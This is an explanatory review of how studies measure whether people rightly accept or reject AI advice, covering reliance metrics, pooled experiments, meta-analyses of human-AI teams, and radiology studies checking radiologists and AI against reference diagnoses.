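# Who is right when humans and AI advisors disagree: what studies of assisted decisions have measured

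## How studies record a disagreement and score who was right

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor reads an X-ray next to software that marks suspicious areas, a bank clerk sees a prediction of whether an applicant will repay, or a judge sees a risk score. When the person and the AI disagree, the person can make two kinds of mistake. Researchers call it over-reliance when the person abandons a correct judgment for wrong advice, and under-reliance when the person rejects correct advice and keeps a wrong judgment.

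The experiments that measure these errors borrow their design from the judge-advisor system, an older set-up in psychology for studying advice between people. An "advisor" makes a recommendation to a "judge", who has to make a decision, and the experimenter records how the judge uses the advice. That research mostly asked how much advice people accept. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues argued in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) that acceptance is a poor target when the AI makes mistakes. Someone who accepts everything performs exactly as well as the AI and adds nothing. Most of these systems are built in the hope of complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone, and that requires the person to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

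Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It is one proposed cause of over-reliance, a behaviour that experimenters can count if the right answer is known. Studies use a reference standard, an independent source such as a biopsy or an expert panel, to decide which answer counts as correct. Any mistake in the reference standard carries over into the results. If a panel mislabels a case, a doctor who was right to reject the software's advice is recorded as under-reliant.

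### First answer, advice, final answer

Schemmer and colleagues used what has become the usual design. Their participants read hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or fake. The correct answers were as reliable as such labels get, because crowd workers had written the fake reviews on request. Participants first read a review, chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction, kept or changed their answer, and rated their confidence again. Each person judged 16 reviews without feedback and earned 12 cents for every correct decision on top of a fixed payment. Half of the 200 participants saw the prediction alone and the other half saw it with an explanation.

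Without a person's first answer, researchers can't tell whether a final answer that matches the AI's means that the advice changed the person's mind or that the person thought so all along. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 of them recorded a decision before showing the advice.

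Asking people for a first answer changes the behaviour under study. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. Having people decide before seeing the AI's answer was one of the methods that reduced over-reliance. The standard way of measuring over-reliance therefore also reduces it slightly, and the measured rates may well be too low for software that shows its answer straight away.

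Over a long session, the AI can also influence people's first answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, 60 patients with each of two AI models. One model was trained on data with far too many dengue cases. As the trials with that model went on, participants chose dengue more often even before they saw its advice.

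### Four outcomes and two rates

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. If a person says "fake", the AI says "fake" and the person stays with "fake", nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

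The other four combinations are the possible outcomes of a decisive disagreement, a case in which person and AI differ and exactly one of them is right. Suppose the first answer was wrong and the advice right. A person who switches has relied on the AI correctly, and a person who stays put has under-relied. Now suppose the first answer was right and the advice wrong. Staying put is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues turn these outcomes into two rates:

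- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers kept ÷ all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice.

In an invented experiment with 1,000 trials and two possible answers per trial, the people are right 70% of the time on their own, and the AI is right 80% of the time.

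| First answer | AI advice | Trials | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 560 | 560 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 98 | 42 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 0 | 60 |

RAIR is 120 out of 240, or 50%, and RSR is 98 out of 140, or 70%. After seeing the advice, people corrected 120 wrong answers and abandoned 42 right ones, so their accuracy rises from 70% to 77.8%. The AI alone would have scored 80%, so there is no complementarity.

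Each rate means little without the other. A person who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of zero, and someone who always gives in has the reverse. The useful comparison is between how readily people switch when the advice is right and when it is wrong. Switching more readily to right advice is called discrimination, and it is distinct from a general readiness to accept advice. A signal detection model, borrowed from research on perception, measures the two separately. In the invented data, people switch to right advice 50% of the time and to wrong advice 30% of the time, so they discriminate somewhat.

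The same subtraction gives only 1.5 percentage points for the hotel-review participants who saw predictions without explanations. Their RSR was 71.9% and their RAIR 29.6%, so they switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time and to right advice 29.6% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants mostly kept their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after the advice.

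von Felten and colleagues got the two rates to move in opposite directions. With the model that had learned from balanced data, RAIR averaged 0.55 and RSR 0.58. With the dengue-heavy model RAIR fell to 0.12 while RSR rose to 0.75. Anyone who had measured only RSR would have concluded that the skewed model made people better judges of advice. In fact they had largely stopped listening, and on average they took its wrong advice (25%) more often than its right advice (12%).

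### How often they differ, who is right, and how often people switch

People mix up three quantities when they discuss these experiments. In the invented data, the person and the AI disagree on 380 of the 1,000 trials, a disagreement rate of 38%. The AI is right in 240 of those 380 disagreements, so the AI-right share, written q, is 63%. People switch in 162 of the disagreements (120 plus 42), a switching rate of 43%. The disagreement rate and q are settled before anyone reacts to the advice, so only the switching rate describes how people respond to it.

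For a task with two options, q follows from the two accuracies if the errors are independent, that is, if the AI is no more likely to fail on the cases where the person fails. Write a for the AI's accuracy and h for the person's. The AI alone is right with probability a(1 − h), the person alone with probability h(1 − a), and so

q = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

With a = 0.8 and h = 0.7, this is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. An AI that is right 80% of the time is wrong in more than a third of its decisive disagreements with a person who is right 70% of the time. Much of the AI's 80% comes from easy cases, where the person mostly agrees with it. If the two are equally accurate, q is 50%, even if each is right 95% of the time.

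There is little reason to expect independence in practice. A blurred image is hard for the person and for the software. One can drop the assumption, because the AI's lead in accuracy, a − h, always equals the share of trials where only the AI is right minus the share where only the person is. If D is the share of all trials that are decisive disagreements, then

q = ½ + (a − h) / 2D.

If the AI's accuracy stays at 80% and the person's at 70%, but both are wrong on 15% of trials instead of 6%, disagreements fall from 38% of trials to 20%, and q, the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, rises to 75%. If the person is also wrong every time the AI is, disagreements make up only 10% of trials and the AI is right in all of them. If the two are never wrong together, they disagree on half of all trials and q is 60%. Shared errors therefore make disagreements rarer and the more accurate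 party more likely to be right in them, so published accuracies alone are not enough to determine how much weight an AI's dissent deserves.

Knowing q is not enough to decide a particular case, but it gives a person a fallback. If nothing about a case shows whether the advice is wrong, the most accurate policy is to always side with whichever party is better on average, a point Schemmer and colleagues take from earlier work on automation. In the invented experiment, people would have reached 80% accuracy by always switching to the advice, but they reached 77.8% by choosing case by case.

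When a question has more than two options, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong. He and colleagues gave 249 people logic questions with four possible answers, so a participant could choose A while the AI recommended C and the correct answer was B. Such a case is not decisive, because switching to the AI's answer only replaces one wrong answer with another. RAIR and RSR exclude these cases, but they count in the switch fraction, which He and colleagues define as switches to the AI's answer divided by all initial disagreements. If the invented experiment had four options, and people and the AI spread their errors evenly over the wrong ones, 40 of the 60 trials where both fail would be disagreements of this kind.

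In many experiments the researchers set q themselves, so it isn't a finding. The hotel-review AI was right about 86% of the time. At that rate, a participant would get wrong advice on about two of 16 reviews, and their own first answer would be correct on perhaps one of those, which is far too few to estimate RSR. Schemmer and colleagues therefore picked reviews so that the AI was right on eight and wrong on eight. Participants were right 55.5% of the time, so the formula for independent errors puts q at about 45% in the experiment. With the AI at its natural accuracy, q would be about 83%, assuming participants did equally well on an ordinary mix of reviews. Similarly, von Felten and colleagues showed 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, although the models scored 82% and 73% on test data. The study by He and colleagues fixed the AI's advice at four right answers in every six.

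This selection does not distort the arithmetic of RAIR and RSR, since each is calculated from only one type of case. But it does make final accuracy and the overall balance of benefit and harm useless for predicting how the same system would perform in daily work.

### The same harm over different denominators

In the invented experiment, people gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 42 times. The size of the problem depends on what that count is divided by.

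| The 42 spoiled answers as a share of | Trials | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All trials | 1,000 | 4% |
| Decisive disagreements | 380 | 11% |
| Trials with wrong advice | 200 | 21% |
| Trials with wrong advice and a right first answer | 140 | 30% |

All four percentages are correct. A hospital that wants to know how many patients a tool will harm needs the 4%. The 30% (100% minus RSR) measures how often people abandon a right judgment when a wrong recommendation contradicts it. The term "over-reliance" becomes confusing when two papers use it for different rows.

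Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of correct first answers changed to incorrect ones, divided by the number of initial disagreements (the 11% row). This rate depends on q. If the AI were right 95% of the time, with errors still independent and people still yielding to wrong advice in 30% of cases, over-reliance would fall from 11% to about 3%, only because there would be less wrong advice.

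An older scoring method ignores the person's first answer and counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view and found it in ten of the 22 studies they reviewed. In the invented data, it counts 102 (42 plus 60) of the 200 trials with wrong advice as over-reliance, or 51%. In 60 of those 102 trials, the person already had the wrong answer before getting the advice. Ten other studies in the review used the scoring of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme from Federico Cabitza and colleagues that gives all eight combinations a name, including the agreements.

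Studies still commonly split results by whether the AI was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, participants who saw no explanations overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time. This figure describes final decisions, but on its own it can't show how often, in the other 60% of cases, participants started with the right answer and abandoned it.

An even cruder measure is the rate at which people follow the AI, regardless of whether its advice is correct. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. At that same rate of following, their accuracy is 100% if they override the AI only when it is wrong and 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

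Of the 22 studies in the review, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen reported a measure of over-reliance on the AI, but only eight reported a measure of under-reliance. Ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Twenty of the studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI.

### When the advice is there from the start

Some experiments show the case and the advice together and record a single answer. Four studies in the review did this, and some of them also used a two-stage version. The single-answer design resembles much real software and avoids the artificial step of having people answer before they see the advice. But researchers can't see whether any one person switched, so they have to infer switching by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group that worked without it.

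If the invented experiment had run this way, the control group would have scored 70% and the assisted group 77.8%. The 7.8-point difference is the 12 points gained from repaired answers minus the 4.2 points lost from spoiled ones. Other behaviour could produce the same difference. For example, people with a RAIR of 75% and an RSR of only 27% would repair 180 answers, spoil 102 and also score 77.8%.

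Comparing the groups separately on cases with right and wrong advice recovers much of the missing information. On cases where the advice was wrong, the control group still gets 70% right and the assisted group 49%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 21 points out of 70, or 30%, which is the same over-reliance rate that the two-stage design gave. The two rates match only if the groups are alike and wrong advice never leads anyone to switch from a wrong answer to the right one. If it sometimes does, the 21 points are again the harm minus the benefit, and the true number of spoiled answers is larger. Either way, the comparison cannot identify which people the advice misled.

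Conversations with a language model are hard to fit into either design. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that the judge-advisor design requires separating the person's contribution from the advisor's. In a chat, people refine their questions over many turns, and the model's wording shapes how they see the problem before they have settled on an answer. The advice may also be partly right. A model may argue for both options and recommend neither, or a user may adopt its argument but reject its conclusion, and it is unclear whether that counts as reliance. For numerical estimates, researchers can use a graded measure called the weight of advice, which records how far a person moves from the first estimate towards the advisor's. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the way.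 There is no measure this simple for an essay or personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final version, and checking later whether the user got what they wanted. The few studies of reliance on language models that they found had mostly avoided the difficulty by asking people to judge whether single factual statements were true or false.

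## What pooled experiments show about people who disagree with an AI

A single experiment measures the two errors for one task, one AI and one group of people. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten existing datasets in *Beyond AI advice* to see what people usually do when an AI contradicts them. The combined data include 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases, each with two possible answers. In two of the datasets dermatologists judged skin lesions, and in another two doctors judged growths in colonoscopy videos. In the other six, people sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, classified beer and book reviews as positive or negative, tried to spot deepfake videos, rated political headlines as true or false, and predicted whether offenders would be rearrested.

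### What happens in 100 cases

Averaged over the datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time, and it disagreed with the person's own answer in about a third of cases. The AI was right in disagreements that made up 21% of all cases, and the person was right in those that made up the other 13%. When they disagreed, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right (relative AI reliance, or RAIR) and kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance, or RSR).

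| Who was right in the disagreement | Per 100 cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI | 21 | 7 (advice adopted) | 14 (advice rejected) |
| The person | 13 | 10 (own answer kept) | under 3 (own answer overturned) |

The counts in the two right-hand columns and the value of q (21 out of 34, or about 62%) are calculated from the published averages. People rejected correct advice about five times as often as they gave up a correct judgment. Part of that gap arose because there were 21 pieces of correct advice to reject and only 13 correct judgments to give up. Most of it arose because people rejected 66% of the correct advice but gave up only 20% of their correct judgments.

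On these figures, advice led people to correct 7.1 answers per 100 and to change 2.6 from right to wrong, a net gain of 4.5. Always following the AI would have gained 8 (21 minus 13). The real gain was probably smaller than 4.5, because Berger and colleagues' direct comparisons of accuracy with and without advice work out to about 3 points. The table's figures are approximate and best used to compare proportions.

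### Two different faults

Someone who disagrees with an AI must then judge whether its advice is right. Berger and colleagues analyse that judgment with signal detection theory, which psychologists also use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. In the pooled data, people who disagreed with the AI accepted its advice 34% of the time when it was correct (the hit rate, or HR) and 20% of the time when it was wrong (the false alarm rate, or FAR).

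The model assumes that each piece of advice leaves the person with some impression of how sound it is. Correct advice makes a better impression on average, but the two bell curves overlap, so some wrong advice looks better than some correct advice. The person accepts whatever passes a personal threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold. Both follow from the two rates:

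d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes zero and smaller proportions become negative. A d′ of zero means that people accept correct and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means that they lean towards rejecting advice, whether it is correct or wrong. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw no explanations had a d′ of 0.04 and a c of 0.56. They were about as reluctant to accept advice as people in the pooled experiments, but much worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

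With h for the person's accuracy and a for the AI's, the model predicts the accuracy of the advised person:

accuracy = h·a + h(1 − a)(1 − FAR) + (1 − h)·a·HR

The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where only the person is right and rejects the advice, and where only the AI is right and the person accepts it. The formula assumes that the person and the AI err independently and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with.

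Low uptake and low discrimination both reduce accuracy, but fixing one doesn't fix the other. The next table starts with the 21 and 13 disagreements per 100 cases and changes one property at a time. All its figures except the pooled rates in the top row are calculated from the model.

| | Accept correct advice | Accept wrong advice | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
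| Pooled rates | 34% | 20% | 7.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Same discrimination, no reluctance (c = 0) | 58% | 42% | 12.3 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Discrimination doubled, same reluctance | 42% | 15% | 8.9 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| Always accept | 100% | 100% | 21 | 13 | 8 |

Removing people's reluctance to accept AI advice produces nearly the same net gain as doubling their ability to tell good advice from bad. But people who only become more willing to accept advice change twice as many correct answers to wrong ones as before, while people who get better at judging advice change fewer. This difference matters to an organisation that considers accepting bad advice a worse error than rejecting good advice, or the reverse.

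There is also a limit to how much accuracy people can gain by changing how willing they are to accept advice. With a d′ of 0.43, even the best possible threshold yields a net gain of about 8.5 answers per 100, half an answer more than accepting everything. At that level of discrimination, choosing case by case is hardly worth the effort if only accuracy matters.

The relative importance of reluctance to take advice and difficulty telling good advice from bad varied across datasets. In the pool's hotel-review data, unaided people scored 51% and the AI 87%. People were poor at telling good advice from bad, but taking more advice would still have helped them a great deal. In the book-review data, people scored 88% and the AI 84%, and people's response bias was already close to neutral. They would have gained nothing by taking more advice and could have improved only by becoming much better at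 telling good advice from bad.

### Letting a second person break the tie

Berger and colleagues built the pool to test a procedure that avoids the second judgment, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, decides. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree.

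Averaged over all datasets, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It was more accurate in every dataset, but by only 0.2 points for beer reviews, and in several others the interval for the difference included zero. It also takes a second person's time whenever a tiebreaker is needed, which happened in 20% of cases for expert endoscopists and 49% for hotel-review readers.

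The gain comes from cases where the AI is right. Tiebreakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, about twice the rate at which advised people adopted its answer. Unlike advised people, tiebreakers have no earlier answer to defend. But they rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised people, because cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead people too. Per 100 cases, tiebreaking corrects roughly 15 wrong answers and replaces 7 right answers with wrong ones. Siding with the AI every time would produce the same net gain of 8, so on average the tiebreaker doesn't seem to add accuracy beyond the AI's own. The procedure does ensure that a human independently reached every final answer.

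The procedure loses its advantage when the tiebreaker is weak. Berger and colleagues also compared it with 16 versions of advice that came with explanations. It did worse than the advice, clearly or narrowly, in three comparisons, all using the hotel reviews, where people do little better than chance. The procedure beat advice by 8 points when the first judge was in the least accurate third of people and by 1.9 points when the first judge was in the most accurate third.

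The tiebreaks in these studies were simulated. Berger and colleagues paired people who had judged the same case without advice and calculated what the procedure would have produced. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed and might judge it differently. The comparison is also between two people and one, so without a test of two advised people who confer, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from keeping the judgments independent and how much from adding a second judgment.

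### How far the averages carry

The four medical datasets contain about 30% of the decisions but only 150 of the 1,229 people. Most of the advice came from older systems, including a classifier that counts words and a logistic regression on criminal records. The only chatbot was ChatGPT 3.5, which judged the headlines. It often answered "unsure" for true headlines, which Berger and colleagues scored as wrong, so its accuracy was 52%. For the beer and book reviews, the original experimenters had picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so q for those reviews partly reflects that choice.

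In six of the datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without advice. In the other four, one group judged the cases with advice and another without, so Berger and colleagues had to infer the switching rates by comparing the groups case by case. Where the advised group had moved away from the AI, they set the acceptance rate for that case to zero, which raises the average. They also entered zero where the whole unaided group already agreed with the AI, which lowers the average even though nobody had rejected any advice.

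*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives raw counts from seven clinical studies that recorded first answers, which allows a check on the rates. The percentages for disagreements below are calculated from those counts.

| Study | AI right in disagreements (q) | Correct advice adopted | Correct answer kept | Accuracy: clinician alone / AI alone / clinician with advice |
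| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 56% | 16% | 91% | 76 / 80 / 77% |
| Heart ECG | 68% | 41% | 86% | 59 / 70 / 66% |
| Spine X-ray | 48% | 81% | 90% | 79 / 78 / 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 68% | 37% | 85% | 73 / 83 / 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 57% | 34% | 85% | 78 / 81 / 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 45% | 34% | 78% | 83 / 80 / 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal growths | 42% | 77% | 64% | 77 / 73 / 80% |

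Five of the seven studies look much like the pooled average, with low uptake of correct advice and strong resistance to wrong advice. The exceptions are the spine and colorectal studies, the only two that used a real AI rather than advice simulated by the experimenters. The difference can't safely be attributed to the real AI, since the spine study had only seven orthopaedists looking at 12 images. Still, clinicians are evidently not always as reluctant to take advice as Berger and colleagues report.

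The colorectal data also supplied two of the ten datasets in the pool, so that row is not independent evidence. Berger and colleagues reported 79% accuracy for the AI on these data and Campagner and colleagues reported 73%, so they must have scored the recordings differently. The doctors gave their two diagnoses at least two weeks apart, and 173 times they changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with the correct one. Some of the switching that such studies record is therefore ordinary inconsistency that would have occurred without any advice.

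### Why people keep their own answers

People were reluctant to take advice long before AI advisors existed. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, described this as egocentric discounting, meaning that people give another person's opinion less weight than their own. When people can revise an estimate, such as the number of calories in an orange, after seeing someone else's, averaging the two is usually the most successful strategy, but they do so in only some cases. *Seeking advice*, a paper on how people sample opinions, calls this underweighting the most consistent finding in research on the use of advice.

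One explanation is that people know the thoughts behind their own opinion but not those behind anyone else's (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012). That would apply even more to a classifier that displays only "malignant" or "benign". A doctor who has noticed an irregular border would have a reason to doubt a "benign" label but would see no reason given for it.

Discounting advice lowers accuracy in the laboratory, but whether it is irrational is debatable. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, defends it as a habit suited to a world where advisors can mislead and trusting them too readily can cause harm. Participants in an experiment face no such advisor but may still follow the habit. This defence is plausible but difficult to test. In a clinic, dismissing a correct warning has the same consequences whatever the origin of the doctor's habit.

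Other researchers have studied whether people distrust machines in particular. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake.

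Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm appreciation*, that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They also describe the earlier evidence as mixed. For example, people relied on friends more than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes.

The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, and many experiments never show participants whether the advice was right. It also matters whose judgment the algorithm is compared with. In several of the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose between the algorithm's forecasts and their own, which is also the choice in a decisive disagreement. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another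 person's. Someone can trust software more than a colleague and still trust their own opinion most. Egocentric discounting could therefore produce the 34% uptake without any special dislike of machines. The pooled data can't show whether it does, because every advisor in them was an AI. One of the dermatology studies also had a group that received advice labelled as coming from peers, but Berger and colleagues used only the group with AI advice.

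### When the pair beats both of its members

The counts also determine whether a person and an AI together outperform each of them alone. Campagner and colleagues proved when this happens, and the condition is simple if people never change an answer the AI agrees with. The pair beats the unaided person if advice repairs more answers than it spoils, and it beats the AI if people override wrong advice more often than correct advice. In the pooled data, advice repaired 7 answers per 100 and spoiled fewer than 3, so people did better with advice than without it. But they overrode wrong advice 10 times and correct advice 14 times, so they did worse than the AI.

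*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known meta-analysis in the field, found the same pattern across a far wider set of tasks. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each is expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores, which puts accuracy, speed and quality on one scale. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The first result may overstate the benefit of adding an AI, because the data showed signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The data showed no such signs for the second result.

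The result depended mostly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

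Better judgment of advice may not be needed to explain the general pattern. Suppose that people always switched at the pooled rates, however good they were at the task. The pair would then beat both partners only within a narrow range of q:

To beat the person: q × 0.34 > (1 − q) × 0.20, so q must exceed 37%.

To beat the AI: (1 − q) × 0.80 > q × 0.66, so q must be below 55%.

People who are reluctant to switch do well when the AI is slightly weaker than they are, because keeping their own answer is then usually right, but they lose the benefit of an AI that is clearly better. The seven clinical studies fit this pattern, although their switching rates differed. Clinicians with advice outperformed both unaided clinicians and the AI alone in the three studies where q was between 42% and 48%, and in none of the four where it was 56% or higher. This pattern doesn't fully explain the result for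 bird photographs. To get from 81% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 9 of their 19 errors per 100 photographs, far more than average uptake would give, so the explanation by Vaccaro and colleagues looks right for that task.

The radiologists reading knee MRIs kept 91% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. They fell short of the AI because they also rejected its advice in 238 of the 284 disagreements in which it was right. Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it, but their counts fit better with people being too ready to reject its advice.

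Results also varied by type of task. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decisions between fixed options, where the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). For tasks in which people create something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero.

Later analyses have qualified these results without overturning them. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are included. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With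 such feedback, the human–AI combination did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. No study in the set had varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could come from something else about those ten papers. It is still reasonable to think feedback helps, since people who never find out when the AI was wrong have little chance to get better at telling when it is.

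The newest figures cover generative AI only. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search the literature, select studies and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). Without the outlying experiments, the second figure is −0.20. The three researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so individual entries may well contain errors. The agents also accepted only peer-reviewed work, so the results lag behind current models.

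Most of this research still doesn't measure how well the AI does alone, which would show whether people were right to override it. Only 54 of the experiments in the 2026 analysis did so, while 451 compared assisted people with unaided ones.

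## Radiologists and image-reading AI checked against a reference diagnosis

Radiology is a good field for studying who is right when people and AI disagree, because a biopsy, a later scan or a second expert can often show which reading was correct. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compared radiologists with image-reading software already on the market. They either counted how often each side was right when the readings differed or reported enough data to calculate it. The AI-right share (q) ranged from less than 1% to 67%.

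### What the four studies counted

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had breast cancer. Each radiologist read all the cases without AI, then read them again after a month's break with software that highlights suspicious areas and scores the risk of cancer. Biopsies confirmed the cancers. The other women had either a benign biopsy or two years of follow-up without a cancer diagnosis.

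*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared fracture-detection software with radiologists' reports on emergency X-rays in Budapest. In February 2024, when radiologists could choose to consult the software, the AI was right in 1,075 of 1,143 readings and the radiologists in 1,067. The difference of 8 must come from the 144 readings where they disagreed, so the AI was right in 76 of those and the radiologists in 68. For November 2023, before the radiologists had access to the software, the same calculation gives 81 disagreements in which the AI was right and 101 in which the radiologists were.

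In the third study, *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) gave seven radiologists 336 X-ray images from 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones brittle. At least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 cases, and they were right in 76 of them.

Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, examined 650 consecutive scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. The software's findings on lung nodules (small growths that may be cancerous) differed from the radiologist's report in 546 scans. A senior thoracic radiologist reviewed those 546 and agreed with the report in all but two.

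| Study and readers | Reference standard | AI right in disagreements (q) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues, 4 consultants | Biopsy or two-year follow-up | 174 of 319 (55%) |
| Goh and colleagues, 4 senior residents | Same | 238 of 380 (63%) |
| Goh and colleagues, 9 junior residents | Same | 560 of 838 (67%) |
| Gurabi and colleagues, no AI available | One musculoskeletal radiologist | 81 of 182 (45%) |
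| Gurabi and colleagues, AI optional | Same | 76 of 144 (53%) |
| Pauling and colleagues, majority of 7 | Two paediatric radiologists in consensus | 10 of 86 (12%) |
| Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues, original reports | One thoracic radiologist who saw both readings | At most 2 of 546 (0.4%) |

### Experienced readers and unfamiliar patients

The Singapore figures show the effect of experience most clearly, because every group read the same mammograms with the same software. The counts imply that the AI alone was right 85% of the time. With its help, consultants were right 84% of the time, senior residents 80% and junior residents 79%. q moved closer to 50% as the radiologists' accuracy approached the AI's.

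In the children with brittle bones, the AI judged 75% of examinations correctly, while radiologists working alone averaged 83%. The AI had scored about 90% in an earlier study of adults. Its maker had not trained it specifically on children with this condition, whose bones look unusual after repeated breaks. In the majority disagreements, 52 of the AI's 76 errors were missed fractures.

Even so, 12% is far too low an estimate of how often the AI would be right against one radiologist. When five out of seven specialists agree, their agreement is good evidence that they are right, and the count leaves out every case where the AI and three or more radiologists were right. The published averages allow a fairer estimate. A radiologist working alone misjudged about 52 of the 336 images, and the AI misjudged 60. In a second round, with the AI's output on screen, the radiologists each switched from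 a wrong answer to the AI's correct one on about 31 images. The AI must therefore have been right against a single radiologist on between 31 and 52 images. Since the AI made 8 more errors, the radiologist must have been right against the AI on 8 more images than that. This puts q between 44% and 46%.

Part of the remaining gap arises because the majority count was per fracture. The AI did worse per fracture than per image because it also had to locate the fracture. Applying the same reasoning per fracture gives a q of roughly 30% to 40% for a single radiologist, still about three times the published figure.

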